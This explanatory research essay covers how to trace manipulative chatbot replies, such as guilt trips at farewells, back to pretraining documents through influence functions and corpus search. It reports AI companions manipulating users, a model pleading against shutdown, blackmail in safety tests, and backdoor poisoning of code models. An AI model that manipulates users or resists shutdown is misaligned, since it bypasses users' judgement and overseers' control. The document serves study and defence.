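# Tracing manipulative language model outputs to pretraining documents

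## Background: manipulative replies, pretraining text and three meanings of "source"

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots built on these models sometimes manipulate their users. A reply may guilt-trip a user who wants to leave, flatter one who hesitates, or threaten one who refuses. Training data attribution methods score training documents by how much they contributed to a given model output. For a manipulative reply, the aim is to find which of the billions of training documents made it likely.

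No published study seems to have taken replies labelled as manipulative, traced them to documents and then tested the result. The evidence comes from related cases, such as a model that pleads not to be shut down, toxic text, state propaganda, and blackmail in safety tests.

### How pretraining works

Developers start with a network whose parameters (millions or billions of adjustable numbers) hold random values. They cut their text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss measures how far off it was:

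loss = −log p(next token | the tokens before it)

If the network gives "leave" a probability of 2% in the sentence "After everything I've done for you, you want to leave," the loss at that token is about 3.9. At 50%, it would be about 0.7.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Taken together the entries point in the direction of steepest increase, so training takes a small step the other way:

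new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

After a training step, the network assigns slightly higher probability to the text it has just processed. Because every prediction depends on the same parameters, the step also makes some other texts more probable and others less probable. This side effect makes tracing both possible and hard. A novel about a mother and her daughter can make a chatbot's reply to a departing customer a little more likely, though the two share no sentence. Each step also averages over many documents, so a researcher can't separate each document's effect by inspecting the finished parameters.

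Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous amount of text. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi describes pretraining its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Across the project, some 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text are synthetic, meaning a pipeline generated or rewrote them. A trace in such a corpus can end at a document that no person wrote, and finding where the guilt trip came from then requires looking at whatever produced that document.

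Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given "I want to close my account", it may well write a second customer's message with the same complaint. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which models first imitate written answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learn from pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and then undergo reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Any of these stages could also teach a model to manipulate, so an assistant's manipulative reply need not come from pretraining.

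Pretraining and post-training are not sharply separated. Both teams insert a "mid-training" stage that continues next-token prediction on more selective data. Olmo 3's data includes instructions and worked reasoning, and K2-Horizon's includes records of an AI agent at work, written in the chat format the later assistant uses. A base model may therefore have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like dialogue before post-training starts.

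### Manipulation, persuasion and deception

Suppose a user tells a companion app that she wants to cancel her subscription. The app could answer:

- "You used the app on 25 of the last 30 days, and the yearly plan would cost you a third less." If the figures are right, this is persuasion. She can check the reasons and weigh them.
- "Our system can't process cancellations before December." If it can, this is plain deception, a false statement meant to be believed.
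- "After all those nights I stayed up with you, you'd just leave me?" This is manipulation. It offers no reason to keep paying and works, if it works, by making her feel guilty.

Writers on manipulation agree that it differs from rational persuasion but disagree about nearly everything else. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason, and counts deception as a special case. For tracing, it helps to treat plain deception separately, because a researcher can look up the factual claim in a lie, while a guilt trip may contain no false sentence.

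Another dispute is whether manipulation has to be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a common definition in which the target lacks full awareness or understanding of the influence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also treats hiddenness as one of the main marks of manipulation, though it does not require every mark to be present. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) points out that people call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation even though they are hard to miss. A researcher who required hiddenness would have to exclude the guilt trip above, even though it is a very clear case of manipulation.

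A workable definition for tracing is therefore broader. A manipulative output is a reply that steers a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, for example through guilt, false urgency or threats, rather than by giving them reasons they could weigh. Threats are a borderline case. Akbulut and colleagues treat coercion separately, as the forced restriction of someone's options, but the encyclopedia lists "emotional blackmail", such as threatening to withdraw friendship unless someone complies, among the everyday tactics of manipulation.

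The definition does not require intention, so we can apply it without deciding whether language models have intentions. It also does not require the manipulation to succeed. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds or their behaviour. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people talk with a chatbot about everyday problems and found that scores from existing manipulation detectors did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. A trace can at best explain why a model produced certain words, not how those words affect a reader.

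Labelling a reply as manipulative still requires some judgement. According to the encyclopedia, making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they plan to do is seriously wrong. The same sentence can therefore be manipulative in one situation and not in another, which complicates both labelling replies and searching for documents "like" them.

### Why ordinary web text could teach it

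*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, built to resemble those that language model developers use. About 81% of the tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Reddit posts supply 3% (89 billion tokens) and public-domain books 0.2% (6 billion). The rest comes from code, scientific papers and encyclopedias.

Manipulative language can enter such a mixture in many ways. People quarrel on forums, and some of them guilt-trip each other. The web holds political propaganda and a lot of sales copy. Philosophers dispute how much advertising manipulates, but few would deny that some of it does. Fiction contains manipulative characters. Researchers building datasets of manipulation have drawn on similar material. The datasets that Shen and colleagues survey include film dialogue, reality television and about 10,000 memes.

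Other pages describe manipulation in order to analyse it or warn against it. The encyclopedia article opens with ten tactics that a man might use on a woman who has refused him, and gives the common names of several, including "gaslighting" and "negging". Self-help pages on toxic relationships often print the actual sentences a manipulator might say. The training loss has no term for the author's attitude, so training on "Beware of a partner who says: after everything I've done for you…" makes the quoted words more probable after a similar lead-in, just as training on a sincere guilt trip makes them more probable in its own setting. How far either effect carries over to a chatbot's conversation with a user is an empirical question.

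Filters remove only some of this text. Soldaini and colleagues ran two classifiers over the web pages, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and deleted sentences that scored above a threshold. A gently worded guilt trip would probably pass both. They also dropped paragraphs that do not end in punctuation, which should remove some sales banners but not a well-punctuated sales letter.

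### Three claims about a source

"The model got this from document D" can mean at least three different things.

1. **Match:** D contains the text of the reply, or something close to it.
2. **Contribution:** training on D raised the probability of the reply.
3. **Necessity:** without D, the reply would not have occurred.

It is easy to slide from one to another, and an invented case shows why nobody should. A companion chatbot answers "I'd like to close my account" with "After everything we've shared, you'd just leave me?" Suppose that the program always returns its most probable reply. The guilt trip has a probability of 31%, a plain confirmation has 30%, and thousands of other replies share the remainder in tiny portions. (Real probabilities for whole sentences are far smaller.) The corpus includes these documents:

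- A manual for support staff prints the guilt-trip line word for word, once, in a list of things never to send. It then shows forty customers who close their accounts and get a plain confirmation.
- A novel has a mother reproach her daughter for moving out, in quite different words.
- An essay complains about the canned goodbyes that companies send. It contains no guilt trip.

Now the developers train the model again, leaving out one document each time.

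| Document left out | Does it contain the line? | Probability of the guilt trip | Probability of the plain confirmation | Reply returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | n/a | 31% | 30% | Guilt trip |
| Manual | Yes | 32% | 29% | Guilt trip |
| Novel | No | 30.5% | 30% | Guilt trip |
| Essay | No | 31% | 33% | Plain confirmation |

For the manual, only the match claim is true. A text search would have led straight to it, even though training on it made the guilt trip less likely. For the novel, only the contribution claim is true. It raised the probability of the guilt trip by half a percentage point, but the reply would have appeared anyway. For the essay, only the necessity claim is true. It didn't make the guilt trip more likely, but it made the plain confirmation less likely, and without it the model would have given the plain confirmation instead.

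The essay's role depends on the chatbot always returning its most probable reply. Many chatbots draw replies at random according to their probabilities. For them, "would not have occurred" has to become "would have occurred less often", which makes necessity harder to distinguish from contribution. And if the corpus holds ten thousand novels with a reproachful parent, no single novel is necessary for the guilt trip, although removing all of them might eliminate it. The sensible candidate for a source is then the whole group.

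Most attribution research is about contribution. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes contribution as a counterfactual about how a model's parameters, and therefore its outputs, would change if developers added one more copy of a training example. An influence function estimates this change without retraining. Using this method, Anthropic found that a small fraction of the training data typically accounts for most of the influence on a reply, but the influence of any one passage was still much smaller than the information in a typical sentence. If that pattern holds for manipulative replies, claims that a single document was necessary for a reply will usually be false, as will headlines such as "chatbot learned threats from this web page".

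### What a trace requires, and who can run one

The three claims require different materials. Finding a match requires only the corpus. Estimating contribution also requires the model's parameters (its "weights"), because the gradients are computed from them. Showing necessity in the strict sense requires a second training run, and therefore the training code, the recipe and the money to pay for it. Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, also help because they let a researcher see when a manipulative reply started becoming more probable and compare the base model with the assistant that developers made from it.

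Developers have full access to their own models and training data. Anthropic, for example, worked on its own pretrained models, with up to 52 billion parameters. Outsiders have far less access, and the word "open" can mislead them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes open weights, where anyone may download the parameters, from full open source, which also includes the training data and code. It describes advertising open-weight models as open source as "open-washing". Training data may also be only partly available. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a model for research by web search, whose developers released their own training data but started from a model whose pretraining data is not fully available. An outsider can therefore trace DR Tulu's replies to its later training data but not to all of its pretraining data.

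That leaves the fully open families. These are three that suit the purpose:

| Models | Parameters | Pretraining text | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | Up to 12 billion | The Pile, 387 billion tokens | Soldaini and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Dolma 3 Mix, about 6 trillion tokens | Ettinger and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon | 0.9 to 375 billion | 5 to 22 trillion tokens, depending on the model | *K2-Horizon* |

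All three come with intermediate checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about twenty from each of several Pythia and OLMo models to study the order in which abilities appear. Olmo also has checkpoints from after pretraining. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the base model and the versions after each main stage of post-training as downloadable without special permission in the autumn of 2026. There is also a fully open family for AMD hardware, which includes the 16-billion-parameter model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), with checkpoints from every major stage.

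K2-Horizon shows why it is worth checking what a developer has actually released. MBZUAI (2026), the university that houses IFM, announced the models on 3 September as fully open, including their training data. But the model card for IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* listed only the final checkpoint as released and the rest as forthcoming. The later technical report lists 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data, but for mid-training and post-training data it refers readers to pipelines that can regenerate the material. The regenerated text may differ from the text the model was trained on.

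It is also easy to confuse a data pool with a data mix. Ettinger and colleagues released both for Olmo 3. The pool has 9 trillion cleaned tokens. They trained the model on the mix, which has about 6 trillion tokens and may include some documents more than once. The model may never have seen a guilt trip found in the pool, so a trace has to use the mix.

An outsider can search public corpora for wording similar to a closed commercial chatbot's reply, but cannot show that the chatbot's developer trained on any document the search finds. An open model is an imperfect substitute. Soldaini and colleagues left Books3, a collection of books at the centre of copyright disputes, out of Dolma, though other developers had trained on it. The books in Dolma are in the public domain, so they are mostly old. A model trained on recent novels may have learned to guilt-trip from text that isn't in Dolma.

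## Choosing the reply to trace and the quantity to measure

A researcher first has to choose which reply to trace, and then choose a number, computed from the model, that goes up when that reply becomes more likely.

In an invented example, a user says goodnight to a companion chatbot, and it answers, "Fine, leave. Everyone does in the end." It could also have answered, "Of course. Talk soon." This second reply is the control, which also responds to the goodnight but without the reproach. A query is a prompt together with the completion under study.

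The exchange is invented, but real ones are not hard to find. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, and the researchers coded the app's next message by hand. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app used one of six manipulative tactics, such as appealing to guilt or hinting at something the user would miss by leaving. An outsider can send the same farewells to a fully open model and trace its replies.

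### Deciding that a reply is manipulative

Akbulut and colleagues label replies by eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They count it as an appeal to guilt to make people feel they have acted badly, including by failing to do something. The goodnight reply fits because it treats going to bed as abandonment.

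A language model judged every response in the study's public-policy conversations. It found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of responses when the instructions told the tested model to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they gave it a covert persuasive goal but did not ask for cues. The 8.8% is not a rate of spontaneous manipulation, because the model was still trying to persuade the user. In a separate set of conversations with simulated users, the corresponding rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, and the rate was 1.9% when the model's only task was to help the user decide.

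The judge's accuracy was 0.948 on clear cases that experts had labelled. On a harder set, made up mostly of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with lay readers only 57.3% of the time. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the hard cases agreed with the judge more often than with the lay readers, but even then the agreement was weak (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study validated the judge only on public policy and did not test companionship. For replies like the goodnight one, a judge model is useful for finding candidates, but people should read whatever it finds.

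Other schemes label larger units. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) score conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including emotional blackmail and fostering dependency. They ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios with a simulated user. Dependency averaged between 2 and 3 points and emotional blackmail less than 1. Their judge also reads the private reasoning the model writes before each message. These scores can help identify a conversation worth tracing, but not the specific sentence to trace. Shen and colleagues instead set up manipulation through the instructions they gave the model. In one of their examples, a chatbot with a hidden incentive to increase dependence tells a lonely user that it can be the one place she comes to. Without that incentive, the same sentence might pass as comfort. If the label depends on a hidden instruction, the query's prompt should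 include that instruction, because the model's probabilities depend on it too.

Choosing the replies that worked best on people would select for effectiveness rather than manipulation, and the resulting collection might contain hardly any guilt trips. In the conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change of belief and behaviour in the model's direction, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on the person's surroundings were associated with more belief change. These correlations were not corrected for the number of comparisons.

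### Four choices about the query

Tracing a single reply, such as "Fine, leave. Everyone does in the end," may turn up documents that happen to share its phrasing. Averaging the measurement over thirty guilt-tripping farewells in different words reduces the effect of these chance matches.

The set should not be much broader than that, though. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in several environments. They counted, for example, how often a model overstated its valuation in a bargaining game and how often it gave a buyer false or misleading answers about a product. For each of five environments, they ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when the instructions permitted it. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings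 agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The mean correlation over the ten pairs of environments was 0.055, and four of the ten were negative.

With only six models, each of those correlations is noisy, and none of the five environments is about guilt-tripping. The result also concerns models rather than documents. Two behaviours could share a source in the training text and still respond differently to later training. But the result counts against treating "manipulation" as one trait with one source. Findings from the goodnight reply might extend to other reproachful farewells, but a researcher interested in dishonest selling would need to trace an example of it.

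The measurement can cover the whole reply or only the manipulative span. If the chatbot had written three friendly sentences about the user's day before the guilt trip, most of the measurement, and so most of the trace, would concern those sentences. Counting only the tokens of the guilt trip, while still letting the model see everything before them, avoids this problem when the manipulation has a clear start and end. In the goodnight reply, the reproach comes from combining the curt "Fine, leave" with the gloomy "Everyone does in the end", so it is better to measure the whole reply.

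The tester can either sample the reply from the model or write it. A model assigns a probability to any text, so a written reply can be traced even if the model would almost never produce it. Sampling avoids explaining behavior that doesn't occur, and it also shows how often the behavior does occur, for example in 9 of 200 replies to a user saying goodnight. Writing the reply lets the tester choose the exact wording, which a good control reply needs. A sensible compromise is to sample the manipulative reply and edit it to make the control. Instructing the model to manipulate is a poor way to get the sample, because the trace may then lead to the data that taught the model to follow instructions.

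The chatbot that guilt-tripped the user is a post-trained model, but the question is about pretraining, so it is natural to compute the measurement on the base model, giving it the conversation as a transcript to continue. Before doing this, the researcher should compare the probabilities of the guilt trip and the control in both models. If only the post-trained model gives the guilt trip a higher probability than the control, post-training is the likelier source.

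### What the log-probability measures

The basic measurement is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. It is a sum with one term per token:

log p(completion | prompt) = Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the completion)

Here is the sum for the goodnight reply, with invented probabilities and with each word and its punctuation treated as one token.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
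| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine, | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| leave. | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Everyone | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| does | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| in | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| the | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| end. | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Whole reply | about 1 in 4.6 million | −15.35 |

Suppose a memoir of a bitter marriage doubles the probability of "leave" after "Fine,", from 0.05 to 0.10. The total rises by log 2, or about 0.69. It rises by the same amount if a book of fables, in which everyone gets what they deserve in the end, doubles the probability of "in" after "Everyone does", from 0.10 to 0.20. By this measurement the two books contributed equally, although only the memoir has anything to do with reproaching people who leave.

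The same goes for documents that make short replies, informal English, gloomy remarks or talk about bedtime more likely. All of these raise the log-probability of the guilt trip, and none of them needs to contain any manipulation. This measurement ranks documents by how much they contributed to making these words likely, and most of what makes any sentence likely is ordinary competence in the language. Tokens that are already nearly certain matter little, since "the" in the table can add at most 0.11, but that only removes the most predictable bits of grammar.

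### Subtracting the control

One remedy is to ask what made the guilt trip more likely *than the control*. Write I(z, reply) for the influence of document z, meaning the estimated change in the reply's log-probability if z counted slightly more in training. The influence contrast is

ΔI(z) = I(z, manipulative) − I(z, control)

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use this formula, which they credit to Ladhak and colleagues. They test it by training small models with and without particular grammatical constructions and facts. The sentences in each pair are as similar as possible. For example, "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so anything that helps the model equally on both sentences cancels out.

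There is another way to see what the subtraction does. An influence score is linear in the measurement, so the contrast equals the influence of z on

log p(manipulative | prompt) − log p(control | prompt)

which is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. The equality is exact only for raw scores. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale the gradients to unit length, so that a few very large ones don't dominate the ranking, and after that the difference between the scores is no longer exactly the influence on the ratio.

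Some invented scores for the goodnight pair show both the benefit and a trap.

| Document | I(z, manipulative) | I(z, control) | ΔI(z) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archive of text messages | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.02 |
| Memoir of a bitter marriage | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.13 |
| Essay mocking breezy sign-offs | 0.00 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The text messages rank highest in the first column because they teach the model to write short informal replies of every sort. Ranking by the contrast moves them to the bottom, but it also puts the essay first, even though the essay only makes the rival reply less likely, like the essay on canned goodbyes in the earlier example. A researcher should therefore report both scores along with their difference.

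The contrast also can't remove features that the two replies don't share. "Of course. Talk soon" is shorter and warmer than the guilt trip and contains no idiom, so the fables would still score well. "Fine, sleep. Everyone does in the end" is a closer control because it changes only one word, keeps the grammar and the gloomy tone, and contains no reproach. But it also raises the score of any document in which people say "leave" more than "sleep", such as a report on an employment dispute. I don't think any single control isolates manipulation here. It seems safer to use several, each matching the guilt trip in a different respect, and look for documents that rank high against all of them.

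### Measuring the trait inside the model

The other remedy is to stop measuring words. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. Researchers have found that some traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. To get a direction for guilt-tripping, one could run a few hundred guilt-tripping farewells and a few hundred plain ones through the model, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Call the result v. The strength of the trait in a text x is then

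f(x) = v · a(x)

where a(x) stands for the activations at the chosen layer. The influence calculation can use f in place of the log-probability and ask which documents increased the model's internal signal for guilt-tripping on the goodnight reply.

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) used an early version of this approach, tracing the predictions of a probe (a small classifier that detects a concept in a network's activations) back to training images. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Concept Influence*, because influence scores for a single reply tend to favour documents that resemble it on the surface.

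The researchers fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. Half of each dataset was harmless. Training on narrow material like this can make a model behave badly in general, and the researchers measured this with a judge model that scored replies from 0 to 100 for "evil" or for sycophancy. They sampled replies from the fine-tuned model, picked those that showed the trait most strongly, and averaged the gradients over them. Using the top five replies instead of the top one made little difference. They then ranked the training examples, removed the highest-ranked ones or kept only those, and trained again.

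Removing the top examples substantially lowered the trait score. Training on only the top 10 to 20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on everything. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an evil score near 1, and the model trained on the selected subset scored roughly ten times that. Kowal and colleagues report that the concept measurement beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

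In one case, a fine-tuned model asked about revenge recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The top-ranked training examples were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking under the ordinary scores, and about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime under the concept scores.

The concept measurement takes about as long as the ordinary one, 1,170 seconds against 1,161 for 1,000 training examples, not counting the preparatory calculation of the curvature. A much faster variant skips the gradients and computes v · a(z) for each training example z, which took 57 seconds. On a real dataset of assistant conversations, this shortcut worked best of all. Training on all the data raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and a score for conversational ability from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples that scored safest under the shortcut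 gave the same conversational score with an evil score of 0.8. But on the faulty-arithmetic data, where the harmful examples don't look evil, the shortcut sometimes failed completely. This is as one would expect, because it is closer to a search by meaning than to an estimate of contribution, and finds examples that display the trait whether or not they taught it to the model.

All of these tests used fine-tuning data. Whether the advantage survives in a pretraining corpus, where the relevant documents are a tiny fraction of trillions of tokens, is unknown. The traits were also different, although sycophancy is at least a relative of flattery. (Anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign. Kowal and colleagues print their formula without the minus sign of the ordinary one, which swaps the two ends of the ranking.)

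Choosing v raises the same problem as choosing a control. If all the guilt-tripping farewells are sad and all the plain ones are cheerful, v will partly measure sadness, and the trace will lead to sad texts such as elegies. A page that quotes guilt trips to warn against them may also activate v as strongly as a page that uses them sincerely. Including sad farewells and advice pages among the plain examples should help, and texts not used to construct v make it easy to check whether it does.

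## Searching the corpus for matching wording and rhetoric

Text search is the easiest method to try when tracing a reply, since it needs only the corpus and can finish in seconds. However, it matches words, so it can miss documents that use the same rhetoric, such as a guilt trip, in different wording.

### Exact search

A program that read trillions of tokens from start to finish for every query would be far too slow. A suffix array avoids this. A suffix is all the text from some position to the end of the corpus. The program lists every suffix, sorts the list alphabetically once, and stores the starting positions in that order. For the eight-word corpus "in the end everyone does in the end", the sorted list looks like this:

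| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | does in the end |
| 2 | 8 | end |
| 3 | 3 | end everyone does in the end |
| 4 | 4 | everyone does in the end |
| 5 | 6 | in the end |
| 6 | 1 | in the end everyone does in the end |
| 7 | 7 | the end |
| 8 | 2 | the end everyone does in the end |

Every occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The two occurrences of "in the end" are in rows 5 and 6. To find them, the program looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats this on that half. With 4.6 trillion suffixes, that takes only about 42 rounds. The number of matching rows is the number of times the phrase occurs.

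A failed search still shows how much of the phrase's opening occurs in the corpus. "Everyone does what they like" is not in the corpus, but it would belong between rows 4 and 5. The closest matches to a missing phrase are always next to where it would go. Row 4 starts with the same two words, while row 5 starts with a different word, so this single search is enough to establish that "everyone does" is the longest opening part that occurs.

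Infini-gram, a search engine from 2024, does this for corpora of trillions of tokens and keeps the sorted list on fast disks. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, used it to build a tool that takes a whole reply as its query. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches all the training data, from pretraining to post-training, which comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

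1. From each token of the reply, OLMoTrace finds the longest span starting there that occurs word for word in the training data. A span can't continue past a full stop or a line break, and it can't begin or end in the middle of a word. Spans that lie inside longer ones drop out.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the smallest products. These tend to be long or to contain unusual words. It keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the reply, rounded up.
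3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each span, picking at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and also snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the user's prompt and the reply, using a formula called BM25.

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations with replies averaging 458 tokens, and the steps took 4.46 seconds on average. A judge model then rated the relevance of the top-ranked document from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.82. The scale measures whether a document is on topic, so for the goodnight reply ("Fine, leave. Everyone does in the end.") a cheerful page about saying goodnight would score higher than a guilt trip about an unpaid loan.

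### Why exact search misses guilt trips

The reproach in the goodnight reply depends on both sentences, but the full-stop rule means OLMoTrace can only match them separately. Because the reply is so short, step 2 keeps only one span, almost certainly "Everyone does in the end." People write that about many things, including paying taxes, giving up on diets and dying. If thousands of pages contain it, the tool retrieves ten at random.

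A researcher could instead query infini-gram for both sentences together. That would remove the harmless pages, but it might well return nothing. It would also miss a novel in which a father tells his son, "Go on, then. I'm used to people walking out on me," because he uses the same tactic as the chatbot without any of the same words. Adjusting the length of the search phrase doesn't help much, since a longer phrase misses more paraphrases and a shorter one brings back the harmless pages.

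A test on computer code shows how little rewording it takes to disrupt a search for matching text. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, cut fragments out of known files and replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, giving each longer word that appeared at least three times a 20% chance of replacement. They then searched 100,000 snippets for the original and scored the result by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right file always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

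| Fragment length (tokens) | OLMoTrace | Hybrid search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace does relatively well on short fragments because they rarely contain a changed name. In longer fragments, each changed name breaks the match into short pieces that appear in many files. The comparison may slightly favor the hybrid search, because its scores seem to come from a set in which only half the fragments had changed names. Still, the gap at 60 tokens is large, and changing names alters a fragment less than the father in the novel alters the goodnight reply.

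### Searches that tolerate paraphrase

BM25 ignores word order, so an interrupted phrase doesn't matter to it. For each word w of the query, it looks at how often w occurs in a document, and adds up

score = Σ IDF(w) × n(w) × (k + 1) / (n(w) + k × L)

Here n(w) is the number of times w occurs in the document, and IDF(w) is larger when fewer documents contain w. L is 1 for a document of average length and higher for a longer one, and k is a constant, often about 1.5. When k is 1.5, a word that occurs four times in a document of average length counts only 1.8 times as much as a word that occurs once, so a page can't reach the top of the ranking just by repeating a word.

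For the goodnight reply, a staff handbook would do nicely: "Everyone must book their leave before the end of the year." The father in the novel scores zero. BM25 tolerates words in a different order, but it still needs the same words. (It is also a common baseline for influence scores to beat.)

Embedding search can find related passages that share no words with the query. A neural network called the encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, or vector, and is trained to give related passages similar vectors. The search returns the passages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's, meaning they point in nearly the same direction. With a suitable index, the time per query grows only logarithmically with the number of passages. Preparing the index takes the most resources. At 100 tokens per passage, a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens makes 46 billion passages. If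 each vector has 1,024 numbers of two bytes, the vectors alone take up about 94 terabytes.

An encoder learns which texts to treat as related from the pairs of texts it is trained on. Gurioli and colleagues trained theirs to match a 60-token fragment with the file it came from, and changed names in half of the fragments so that the encoder would learn to ignore them. Their hybrid search uses the encoder to fetch 100 candidates, then reorders them by the short character sequences they share with the query. The encoder might find the father's line, but the reordering would push it back down because it again relies on shared wording.

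An encoder trained mostly on topics would probably put the goodnight reply near other farewells, including affectionate ones, and a guilt trip about an unpaid loan near pages about loans. Training an encoder on pairs of guilt trips from different settings could teach it to ignore the setting, as Gurioli and colleagues' encoder ignores names.

### Letting a model judge the candidates

Another remedy is to fetch candidate documents with a rough search and have a language model read them. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, a tool that uses this method to investigate backdoor attacks, starting from one bad completion. In a backdoor attack, someone plants examples in a model's training data so that the model writes insecure code whenever a certain cue appears.

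First, a language model generates a summary of the unsafe behaviour that covers the type of flaw, its standard form, and other ways of writing it. Next, an encoder compares the insecure code with each function in every fine-tuning file and gives the file the score of its best-matching function, because the planted part may be only a few lines in a long file. Finally, the language model uses the summary to label each candidate yes or no for whether it shows the same unsafe behaviour.

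In the main tests, Gao and colleagues mixed 20 planted examples (140 for one type of attack) into 80,000 clean files. According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants*, CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the planted examples. It sent 500 candidates to the judge model, took about 47 seconds per case and cost roughly a third of a dollar. Removing the files it identified brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Help Net Security cautions that the three insecure patterns in the main tests are common in ordinary code, so the false positive rate means little unless the clean files included harmless code that resembles them. It also notes that the same model, GPT-4.1, wrote the summaries and judged the candidates.

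CodeTracer's pipeline would need some changes to search for guilt trips. The summary is easy to write, and could be "treats an ordinary goodbye as abandonment, to make the other person feel guilty." But CodeTracer searches with only the raw code, because explanatory prose matches code badly. The raw goodnight reply is too tied to its own wording to be used this way. A researcher could instead ask a model to write the same reproach for a mother, a landlord and a former bandmate, then search with each version. Novels would have to be split into short passages, for the same reason that CodeTracer splits files into functions.

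The harder problem is that CodeTracer was tested on cases where the right answer is known. Gao and colleagues planted the examples and assume that the pretraining data is clean, so the files that show the behaviour are also the files that caused it. A pretraining corpus might hold a million guilt trips that nobody planted. Sending 500 candidates to the judge would then cover at most 0.05% of them, and even a judge that read all million without error could not identify which ones had affected the model. The judge would also need a rule for advice pages that quote guilt trips to warn against them.

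### Does a match show that the model copied?

Das, Jain and Chadha (2025) argue in *TRACE* that unsafe replies often come from memorised text that resurfaces when someone gets around a model's safety training. Their system, TraceAlign, searches a suffix array for spans of an unsafe reply. In one of their illustrations, a reply matches passages from clinical reports and health forums, which they take as evidence that old training text has resurfaced.

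This suffix array covers only sources already picked out as unsafe, so any match will be with an unsafe source, even if many harmless pages contain the same words. In the same way, an index of nothing but gardening forums would match "Everyone does in the end" to a gardening forum.

Das and colleagues try to exclude commonplace phrases by keeping only spans that occur at most three times in the index. But a phrase can be rare among unsafe documents and very common elsewhere. They also give each span a "Belief Conflict Index":

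BCI(span) = −Σ log P(token)

where P(token) is how frequent the token is in the training data. A span that scores above 20 counts as high risk. The formula contains nothing about beliefs or conflict, only length and unusual words. With plausible word frequencies and natural logarithms, "Everyone does in the end" scores about 31 and "See you on Thursday" about 28. Either would count as high risk if it happened to match something in the index.

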